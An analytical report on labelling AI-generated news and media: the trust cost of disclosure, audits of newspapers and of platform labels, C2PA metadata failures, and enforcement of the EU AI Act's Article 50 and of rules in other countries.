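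Other experiments have found no clear drop in engagement. Wittenberg and colleagues found almost no effect of a plain AI label on sharing or liking. LeeYouk cites a comparison of label designs by Gamage and colleagues, in which adding a label did not significantly change how people said they would engage with a post. Both studies measured only what people said they would do, so a small drop in real engagement is still plausible, though its size probably depends on the platform and the label.

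AI writing itself seems to attract readers. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same authors and found that those written or edited with AI received more comments and reactions. The same paper cites research on TikTok in which AI labels reduced engagement. If both results hold more widely, publishers would get the most engagement by using AI without disclosing it. But the LinkedIn comparison was not an experiment. Authors may use AI for the posts they care about most, and those posts might have done better anyway.

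In interviews for LeeYouk's research, one producer of finance content admitted using AI to extend magazine images without disclosing it. The producer considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would see a label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. This is one person's account, but it shows how a broad label can discourage creators from disclosing even modest uses of AI.

### The incentive to stay silent

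An honest publisher pays the disclosure penalty every time it labels something. A silent one pays only if someone finds out. Let *d* be the cost of disclosing, *e* the loss of trust from exposure, *f* the fine that follows exposure and *p* the chance of exposure. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only when

*d* < *p* × (*e* + *f*).

Suppose a publisher loses 10 units of goodwill if it discloses its use of AI and 20 if it is caught hiding it. Without a fine, it does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent. A fine equivalent to losing another 80 units would lower that threshold to 10 per cent. The greater damage from exposure is therefore a weak deterrent on its own if readers rarely detect AI and authorities rarely investigate.

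Publishers have other reasons to disclose, including professional ethics and the wish to keep loyal readers. But Toff and Simon conclude that outlets that lose trust when they disclose may have less incentive to do so. Schilke and Reimann add that this loss of trust can encourage people to hide their use of AI, and can fall selectively on those who comply with disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

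European publishers can also avoid the penalty for labelled text by using Article 50's exemption for edited articles. This gives a publisher that fears losing readers a reason to edit its AI-written articles properly, which could improve accuracy more than the label would, but also a reason to do only the minimum that counts as review. Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption, so a broadcaster that openly uses a cloned voice must label it even if an editor checks the script.

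### Whether a universal duty would remove the penalty

Defenders of mandatory labels can reply that the penalty arises because disclosure is voluntary. When few publishers disclose, those that do look unusual and lose readers to competitors that use the same tools in secret. If every publisher had to disclose and regulators enforced the rule, a label would no longer single out honest publishers.

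Schilke and Reimann's experiments test part of this reply. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so telling people that a rule required the disclosure did not prevent the loss, though the experiments do not rule out that a mandate reduces it. A mandate may also remove one advantage of disclosing, because readers have less reason to credit a publisher for honesty when the law requires disclosure.

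A universal duty to label could still remove the competitive disadvantage of disclosing. Suppose that two outlets use AI in the same way and that a label lowers trust in each by 0.4 points, as in Toff and Simon's experiment. An outlet that discloses alone falls 0.4 points behind the other, but the gap closes if both disclose, because both lose the same amount of trust. An outlet that writes everything without AI would gain on both, which is a fair result if readers value human work. An experiment on how people judge a single discloser cannot show whether a universal duty would remove the disadvantage, because that depends on what competitors do.

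The levelling also requires near-complete compliance. If only conscientious publishers obeyed a duty to disclose, they would be worse off than with no duty, because they would have to disclose while their competitors could stay silent. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann argue that the threat of exposure could make people comply with a mandatory policy if organisations enforced it strictly, for example with AI detectors. Strict enforcement would raise *p*, but a publisher that had hidden nothing could suffer the larger penalty for exposure if a detector wrongly flagged its work.

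The penalty might shrink as people get used to AI. In Toff and Simon's survey, 16.4 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI in news thought it wrote articles better than humans, compared with 8.9 per cent of the others. Schilke and Reimann also found a smaller penalty among people with a favourable view of technology, though it did not disappear even among frequent users of AI. These are differences between people at one point in time, and people who like AI may be more inclined to read about it and use it. A better test would measure trust in the same outlets before and after a labelling duty takes effect, and compare the change with that for outlets in a country without such a duty.

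Another option is to reward disclosure. LeeYouk built a prototype feed that records how creators used AI in each post and displays their history of disclosure, so that honesty can improve their reputation. Fifteen creators and fifteen viewers tried it. Viewers used the histories to judge whom to trust, but even when they thought well of a creator's disclosure, they did not always trust what the picture showed. Such a system would also have to stop creators from building a record of honest disclosures on trivial posts and then hiding their use of AI on an important one.

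## How much AI-generated news and media is labelled

The drawbacks of disclosing AI use would matter less if publishers disclosed it anyway, but American newspapers seldom do. Social media platforms label far more AI-generated content, but they still leave most deepfakes about subjects such as war and floods unlabelled.

### Disclosure in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that some passages seemed human-written and others AI-written.

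The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 2 and 7 per cent. An earlier check, which Russell and colleagues still report in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, found five disclosures in 100 articles. Readers could rarely learn more from a newspaper's AI policy, because 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public one. Twelve publicly allowed some use of AI, and two prohibited it.

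Because the sample included only one article from each newspaper, it may understate disclosure in chains that publish AI text in bulk. For example, Pangram flagged 81 per cent of the weather reports from Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for those reports. If a few owners label thousands of routine reports, the share of all AI-written articles that carry a disclosure could be well above the sample's 3.5 per cent.

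Some newspapers may fail to disclose AI use because they do not know about it. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces from summer 2025 and 0.7 per cent of other articles. Guest contributors were much more likely than staff columnists to have a piece flagged, and editors cannot disclose AI use that contributors have not told them about. Russell and colleagues recommend asking contributors to declare any AI use when they submit an article. They also found a human-written story with a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated, probably because the source had sent it to the reporter that way.

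Labels might have helped readers of these newspapers to judge accuracy. When the researchers fact-checked 200 articles, they found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the 100 that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 it had classed as human-written. Unlike in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, AI authorship was a sign of lower accuracy.

### How far to trust the detector

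The share of articles that a detector flags depends on its mistakes as well as on how much AI text there is. If *a* is the true share of articles with AI text, *g* the share of those that the detector catches, and *w* the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Wrong flags matter most for the finding on disclosure, because a journalist who used no AI has nothing to disclose. Pangram's maker puts the rate of wrong flags, *w*, at 0.001 per cent for news. Russell and colleagues tested this on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10 per cent. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 170 articles in the summer collection, which is one in every hundred it flagged. Only about two of the 200 articles in the disclosure check would be wrong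 flags, which barely changes the result.

The same error rate makes false alarms a larger share of flags where AI text is rare. At that rate, about one in seven of the flagged non-opinion articles in the three national newspapers would be a false alarm.

Opinion pieces in national newspapers are also an imperfect test for local news, which includes formulaic weather and sports reports. As a partial check, a second commercial detector, GPTZero, matched Pangram's classification for 78.4 per cent of 500 news articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 98.4 per cent of 500 that it had classed as human-written. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6 per cent of articles, close to Pangram's 9.1 per cent, though the two would often flag different articles. Both detectors could still make the same mistakes, and if both miss some AI text, the true share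 is higher.

Four of the eight authors work with Pangram, according to the university news site Maryland Today. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a finding that undisclosed AI is common. The checks on older articles and with a rival detector reduce this concern, as do the published links to the articles. Anyone can also look for a disclosure without a detector.

No law required most of these newspapers to disclose AI use in the summer of 2025, so the audit does not show that they broke the law. Even under Article 50, many of the articles might qualify for the exemption for edited text. Some of the mixed articles may be a journalist's own work polished with AI. The audit therefore supports the view that few publishers will disclose AI use voluntarily, but it cannot show how many would comply if the law required it.

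Repeating the audit where such a duty applies would help answer that. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), the project's public log, records that the team added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but it gives no new count of disclosures. No similar audit of European news text since August had come to light by early December.

### Test posts on five platforms

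Auditors can avoid the uncertainty of detecting AI-generated images and video by making and posting the content themselves. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, did this in October 2025 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label AI content. The platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts, or 33 per cent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

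Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. They declined to comment on the record, but said labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google and LinkedIn did not reply.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

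### How an image loses its label

Many of the March failures seem to have happened because a generator wrote its mark in one place and a platform looked for it in another. IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, identified the mismatches.

An AI-generated image can go unlabelled even when all the companies involved have adopted a recognised standard and nobody has tried to hide anything. Google's Gemini, for example, marks its images as AI-made with a standard tag, the digital source type, inside the signed C2PA metadata, known as the manifest. In March, LinkedIn read the manifest and labelled such images, but a newspaper's Gemini illustration would have had no label on Instagram or Pinterest. Instagram apparently looked for the tag only in the ordinary photo metadata, where Meta's own generator writes it. Pinterest checked both places but could read only OpenAI's simpler manifest, because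 Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard.

The mismatches also explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied, since each covered two of the three generators. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. If Indicator had tested only Meta's images, LinkedIn would have scored zero.

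An image can lose its mark again after a platform has labelled it. *Drowning in AI Slop*, the September 2026 study of platform labels, found that platforms had removed most of the metadata from downloaded copies of its test posts. Signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read survived, but a platform that checks only metadata would not find them. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own label to the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled picture and posts it elsewhere may therefore unknowingly share it without a label.

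Finally, a platform can read the mark without showing users a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it. In August 2026, Instagram and YouTube still put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

IPTC recommends that generators write the tag in both places, which would fix some of these failures without any new technology.

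### Coverage since August 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* is the only known audit of labels that uses data from after 2 August 2026. In late August, researchers from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen used new accounts to collect 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Their search terms included fifteen about risks to society, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

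Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts for signs of AI. They applied the Commission's definition of a deepfake from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience, which set a low threshold. At least two people judged each post, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33 per cent) carried one of the platform's AI labels, added by either the platform or the creator. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20 to 47 per cent. The deepfakes with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

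Labelling was more common in the sample as a whole, where 58 per cent of the posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered had a platform label or a visible notice in the picture. Some of the notices were only a small Gemini symbol in a corner. Labelling was least common for the fakes that matter most to news. Posts from the AI searches raised the average, probably because creators who write "deepfake" in a caption are also willing to label the post.

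The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried an AI label even though the researchers saw no clear signs. The platforms may have detected AI that the researchers could not see, or mislabelled real footage. The sample also leaves out fakes that platforms had already removed.

The 33 per cent figure is not a rate of legal compliance, which the study was not designed to measure. Article 50 does not require hosting platforms or private individuals to label content, and many of the posts were from before August.

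On 21 September the researchers ran their own upload test. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them from empty accounts and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent, although 15 of the 17 files carried readable marks.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
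|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The tests used different tools, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But Instagram's increase is too large to be due to chance, and it labelled all four files from Google and OpenAI, whose marks it apparently could not read in March. TikTok, however, missed both of OpenAI's files, although its policy mentions C2PA metadata, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and from X's Grok.

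### What test uploads can show

Test uploads are good at finding faults because the auditor knows that AI made the file and can check that its mark is intact. A missing label therefore means that the platform failed to read the mark or chose not to label the file. Repeating the test with the same tools can also show whether the platform has fixed the fault.

Audit results are a poor guide to how much AI-generated content is labelled in a real feed. Auditors choose which generators to use and how many files to take from each, and they usually upload the files straight from the generator to the platform. Ordinary users crop and re-save pictures, copy them from other apps and use tools that leave no mark, and some remove marks deliberately.

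Let *m* be the share of AI-generated posts that reach a platform with a readable mark, and *h* the share of those that the platform labels because of the mark. Let *v* be the share of all the remaining AI posts that get a label in some other way, for example because the creator declares the use of AI. Coverage is then

*c* = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m* × *h*) × *v*.

A test with marked files mainly measures *h*. Suppose that *h* is 60 per cent and, to use two invented figures, that 40 per cent of AI posts arrive with a mark and 10 per cent of the posts not labelled through a mark get a label in some other way. Coverage would then be about 32 per cent. Even if the platform labelled every marked post, coverage would be only 46 per cent. This may partly explain why the platforms labelled 61 per cent of the test uploads but only a third of the deepfakes in the risk searches.

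### Counts without a denominator

Platforms prefer to publish the number of labels they have applied. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) states that users saw "AI info" labels on more than 330 million Instagram items over 29 days in October 2024. TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

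These counts show that labelling happens on a large scale, but not what share of AI-generated items is labelled, because they leave out unlabelled items. If Instagram carried 400 million AI-generated items that month, 330 million labels would cover about 83 per cent of them, but if it carried 4 billion, they would cover only about 8 per cent. A rising count could mean better labelling or more AI content.

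In the collection of posts used in *Drowning in AI Slop*, 34 per cent of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 5 per cent on X. This could be because Instagram labels more of its AI content or because a larger share of its posts are AI-generated.

Meta also reports more than a trillion label views on Instagram for the same 29 days. It counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone notices it. Users clicked or otherwise acted on the label about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views. Few people sought the further information behind the label, though others may have read it without clicking.

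Public records do not show the total amount of AI-generated content, which is needed to work out what share is labelled. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms file their moderation decisions in an open database, but users cannot filter it for labels. Among the four platforms in the September study, only Instagram files entries that allow a useful breakdown of decisions on synthetic media, and nearly all of those decisions were to remove or demote content.

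### How platforms have changed their rules

In May 2026, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced more visible labels for realistic AI content, placed directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube also began to label realistic AI content that its own software detects, even if the creator hasn't declared it. This probably explains why it labelled a September test video from the generator Luma, which had a visible watermark but no metadata. Creators can remove these labels if they disagree with them, except in certain cases, such as when YouTube's own tools made the video or C2PA metadata records that it is fully AI-generated, so the labelling of other videos still depends on creators' honesty.

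Until recently, Instagram did not require creators to label realistic still images. A Meta help page listed only video and audio as realistic content that needed a label, so a creator could post an invented news photograph without a label and not break the labelling rules. X had no labelling requirement for creators as of August 2026, although it banned some kinds of deceptive synthetic media.

Instagram announced a stricter policy on 2 December 2026. Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that creators must now label realistic images as well as video and audio. When Instagram detects an unlabelled post, it will stop recommending it until the creator adds a label or wins an appeal. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule may face wider limits. Minor edits and obvious cartoons are exempt, and Instagram says a label will not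 itself reduce a post's reach. It will also warn creators before they publish a file that contains signs of AI, which should prevent some accidental omissions. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the policy also covers Facebook, but questioned whether Meta would enforce it effectively.

The policy gives creators a stronger reason to disclose AI use, since hiding it can now reduce their audience. But Instagram can penalise only the posts it detects, and it admits that its systems miss some AI-generated posts. The policy's effect on those posts depends on whether creators fear detection enough to label them.

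Stricter detection may also harm authentic news. Instagram has said that its systems "may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). If the software flags a news agency's real photograph, the agency can request a review, but the photograph will reach fewer people in the meantime. Future audits should therefore upload real news photographs as well as AI images. Neither Indicator's tests nor the September upload test did this.

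## Who enforces the rules, and what they have done so far

As of early December 2026, no EU authority was known to have opened an investigation or imposed a fine over a missing AI label. Article 50 had applied for only four months, and in September several member states still had no regulator to enforce it. Elsewhere, China has removed large quantities of unlabelled AI content, South Korea has postponed its fines, and a federal court in California has struck down a law that required labels on some election deepfakes.

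### Supervisors and fines in the EU

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, supervise the labels that publishers apply. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can investigate and demand documents, data sets and source code. They can also fine a company and order it to correct a breach. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

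The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus extended this supervision to AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). If ChatGPT failed to mark its images, the AI Office would therefore probably handle the case, while a national authority would deal with a newspaper that published one of those images without a label.

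The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Fines of this size would hurt, but they deter only publishers who think they might be caught.

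### How many countries have a regulator

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, counted nine countries that had designated both main types of authority the Act requires. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one authority in place, and six had appointed no authority.

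The two counts overlap less than their totals suggest. The Commission's list left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute considered complete, and included three countries whose decisions still needed final adoption. Germany passed its law in July, which would bring the institute's count to ten. Brinsa reports that on the Commission's list of 7 September, several countries still had no authority and others were awaiting final approval of their choice. No official total for the end of the year had been found.

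Even a country with a designated authority may not be ready to enforce the labelling rules. The institute lists Denmark as complete because a law in force since August 2025 named its digital agency as the coordinating authority. Yet the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. The two accounts may differ because the 2025 law covered only the parts of the AI Act that already applied.

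In Germany, the federal states are responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on news. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, announced on 29 July that it had become the central authority and complaints office for the AI Act. But the implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), assigns oversight of media companies' use of AI for journalism or advertising to authorities under state law. The Bundesnetzagentur must forward readers' complaints about unlabelled news articles to the state authority. This prevents a federal agency from overseeing journalism, but states could interpret the same exemption differently.

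Some publishers that volunteered to follow the Code of Practice also lack a supervisor. Most of the news organisations that signed it are Greek or Lithuanian. By June, Lithuania had named its communications regulator as supervisor, but Greece had not appointed an authority.

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires that authorities be given enough money, equipment and permanent staff, but no official figure has come to light for how many national officials work on labelling. The staff numbers in the press are for other work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, refers to the EU unit that evaluates AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit. These figures suggest that the AI Office is short of people, but they don't show how many officials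 are available to check newspapers.

### Four months without a public case

The Commission's best-known enforcement step under the AI Act so far concerns safety incidents, not labels. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Authorities may be examining labelling complaints in private, so the lack of a public case does not prove that they have done nothing.

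Four months is also a short time for a European investigation. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. Part of the case concerned another kind of label, the blue tick, which the Commission considered X to have sold in a deceptive way. At a similar pace, a labelling case that began in August 2026 would end in the second half of 2028.

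### When an AI-drafted story needs no label

A publisher qualifies for the exemption for AI-written text only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation has editorial responsibility for it.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the exemption strictly, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. Review means examining the substance of the text, including its facts, and superficial, formal or automated checks do not count. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. The public must also be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility.

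Suppose a local newspaper gives an AI system the minutes of a council meeting, and puts the system's 400-word story about a vote to close a swimming pool on its website. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. The story reports facts to the public, and a local council decision is a matter of public interest. Without the exemption, the newspaper would have to label the story.

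Before publication, a reporter checks the votes and dates against the minutes, phones a councillor to confirm the closing date and corrects a misleading sentence. An editor reads and approves the story. The website names the company responsible for the content. The newspaper can then publish the story without a label, even though AI wrote nearly all of it. Small changes to this process would mean the story needed a label.

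| What happens | Is a label due? |
|---|---|
| The reporter checks the facts, the editor approves the story and the site names who is responsible | No |
| The editor glances at the draft and approves it | Yes, because the check is superficial |
| A second AI system checks the facts and nobody else does | Yes, because automated checks do not count |
| AI adds a paragraph about repair costs after approval | Yes, unless a person reviews the new version |
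| AI corrects the spelling after approval | No, because the change is not substantive |
| The site does not show who holds editorial responsibility | Yes |
| The story includes a realistic AI image of residents protesting | Yes, on the image, because the exemption covers only text |

The law firm Reed Smith says that text generated before 2 August 2026 but published on or after that date needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption. For deepfakes, the relevant date is when the deployer generated them.

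### Does the exemption remove most news?

Publishers' main argument for the exemption is that they are already legally responsible for what they print. If the swimming pool story libelled a councillor, the newspaper would be liable whether a reporter or an AI system had written it. They can also argue that a label on a carefully checked story would mislead, since many readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI wrote the whole article without help. Having to label every use of AI would also impose the disclosure penalty on outlets whether or not they check their work.

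Critics reply that almost everything a professional newsroom publishes is under some kind of editorial control. Piasecki and colleagues warned in 2024 that a broad reading of the exemption would leave the rule covering very little. They proposed exempting publishers only if a journalist had substantially transformed the AI text, not merely paraphrased it.

The guidelines, published almost two years later, address part of this objection. An outlet cannot avoid labels just by having an editor in charge, and a website that publishes hundreds of unchecked AI articles does not qualify for the exemption. But the guidelines require a journalist only to check the text, not to rewrite it. A newspaper could fact-check an AI draft, find nothing wrong and publish it word for word without a label.

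A genuine fact-check may protect readers from errors better than a label, but it does not tell them whether AI wrote the news. No one knows how much news the exemption covers, because outsiders cannot see which articles were properly reviewed. The high error rate that Russell and colleagues found in AI-written articles in American newspapers suggests that many of them would have failed the European test, although careful editors also miss mistakes.

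### Proving a breach

An authority that receives a complaint about an unlabelled article has to establish whether AI wrote it. Hidden marks will often be missing, partly because, Reed Smith reports, the final guidelines exclude short outputs and AI translations from the marking duty. Detection software can identify suspicious articles, but its estimate is weak evidence against a publisher who denies using AI.

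The better evidence is in newsrooms' drafts, prompts and editing histories, which would also help to show whether anyone reviewed the text. However, the Code does not require publishers to log each article, so these records may not exist. An authority might do better to look for patterns. For example, an editor who approves 120 AI-written stories in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which is unlikely to be enough to check the facts.

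The rule can also be hard to enforce against publishers outside the EU. According to Reed Smith, the guidelines can apply to a deepfake posted on the open internet if it is used in the EU, even when the publisher did not target Europeans. But an authority would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous site with no office, staff or money in Europe.

Companies have modest incentives to sign and follow the voluntary Code, though signing does not establish that a publisher complies with the rules. The Commission has said that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, and authorities may reduce a publisher's fine for following it. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported before the rules took effect that experts feared technical gaps and a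 lack of common standards would undermine enforcement.

Responsibility is also divided between companies. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, gives the example of a financial company that has a talking AI adviser on its website and publishes AI-written market commentary. The company and its AI supplier may each be responsible for different disclosures.

A single news video can involve three companies. Suppose a newspaper makes a deepfake with a commercial AI system and posts it on Instagram without a label. The AI Office or a national authority would check whether the AI company had marked the file, and a national authority would deal with the newspaper's missing label. The Commission would supervise how Instagram reduces systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. The newspaper may use Instagram's labelling tool, but it remains responsible for the label. Instagram does not become a deployer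 by displaying a label.

A complaint to Instagram about an unlabelled AI-generated post may achieve little, because the Digital Services Act does not make labels compulsory. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites legal scholars who argue that a breach of the disclosure rules in Article 50 of the AI Act is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove a post. The platform must still enforce its own terms, so a stricter company policy on labels may bring faster results than Article 50.

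### China, India and South Korea

To show that a country does not enforce a labelling rule, critics would need evidence that an authority knew of breaches and had the power and time to act, but did nothing. There is no clear case of this under any of the four sets of rules below.

| Place | In force since | Main sanction | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | August 2026 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No known case |
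| China | September 2025 | Removal of posts and penalties for accounts | Large campaigns with official totals |
| India | February 2026 | Platforms can lose legal protection for users' posts | No known official count |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Fines of up to 30 million won | Fines postponed for at least a year |

China has the most active enforcement record. In February 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than 540,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content. This is strong evidence that Chinese authorities enforce the rules, but it does not show how much AI content is labelled, because the regulator gave no figure for the unlabelled items that remained.

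The totals also combine missing labels with other offences, such as spreading false information or impersonating celebrities. The regulator was removing material on this scale before the new measures began. In June 2025 it reported removing about 960,000 items in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. A government that can order platforms to delete content can do so without a labelling law, and it can use such a law to remove criticism as well as deception. The Chinese figures are therefore a poor guide to what a European regulator could or should achieve.

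South Korea's government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines under the AI Basic Act, to give companies time to adapt. Even after that, the maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, would mean little to a large AI company. The absence of fines in 2026 reflects this policy and is not evidence of whether the authorities will enforce the labelling duty later.

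In India, a platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that normally shields it from liability for users' posts. Losing it could be more serious for a social media company than a fixed fine, but somebody has to bring a case before a court can decide whether the protection has gone. Without official figures on such cases, it is unclear how often the threat leads to action.

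### American courts and compelled labels

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts most readily allow compelled disclosure in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a lawyer's advertisements if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. It warned that unjustified or unduly burdensome requirements could still be unconstitutional.

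News has stronger protection. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A Maryland law came closer to a labelling rule by requiring online platforms, including news sites, to publish information about who had bought political advertisements. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing this requirement against a group of newspapers, even though the required information was factual.

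The leading ruling on deepfake labels arose from a parody that Christopher Kohls posted in 2024. It mimicked a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement and imitated her voice. California then passed a law against materially deceptive election content, which allowed parody only if it carried a label. On a video, the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen of Kohls's video and obscure its message. In August 2025 he ruled the law unconstitutional. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

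These rulings do not make every AI label unconstitutional. The California law restricted political speech, and its label was unusually large. A district court's reasoning does not bind other American courts, which may view a smaller notice differently. Article 50 is milder, because a deepfake in an evidently satirical work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. But the European Commission does not extend this lighter treatment to news reporting, and the ordinary labelling duty applies to deepfakes that are both creative and informative.

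New York's FAIR News Act would raise the question directly if Governor Hochul signed it. Its defenders could argue that "AI-generated" is a short statement of fact, much like the disclosures the Supreme Court accepted in *Zauderer*. Publishers could reply that a news article is not an advertisement, and that readers take the label as a warning. Altay and Gilardi's finding that an AI label lowers belief in accurate headlines would support the publishers, since it suggests that an accurate label can still damage truthful speech. The state would then have to explain why a less intrusive measure, such as voluntary disclosure or action against specific falsehoods, would not be enough.

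## Whether labels can reach people who mean to deceive

Critics argue that a labelling duty binds only people who are willing to disclose. A regulator can at least try to make a newspaper use labels, because the newspaper has an address, a reputation and a bank account, but someone who fabricates a scandal to swing an election usually hides behind a false name. The objection predates most of the rules. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) questioned the value of visible labels partly because bad actors can easily bypass them.

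The argument depends on the assumption that a fake works only if the audience does not know it is fake. A deceiver who disclosed the use of AI would lose most of the benefit of the fake, whereas an honest publisher who does so loses a little trust. Exposure also does a deceiver less harm, since an anonymous account has no reputation to lose and its owner can open another.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model in which creators weigh the disclosure penalty against the risk of getting caught hiding their use of AI. Requiring disclosure is the platform's best policy only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. As AI improves, the best enforcement policy changes from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to none. But the creators in the model all earn their living from viewers, and a platform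 can cut off that income, so the model describes a commercial video channel better than a state propaganda unit.

### What a missing label tells the reader

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 items. AI made 200 of them, and 20 of those are deceptive fakes whose makers never label them. If the honest makers of the other 180 label 90 per cent of them, 162 items carry a label, none of them deceptive. The 838 unlabelled items include 38 made with AI, 20 of them deceptive. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of honest labelling.

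| Honest AI items with a label | Unlabelled items | Share of these made with AI | Share of these that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 946 | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 838 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| All | 820 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

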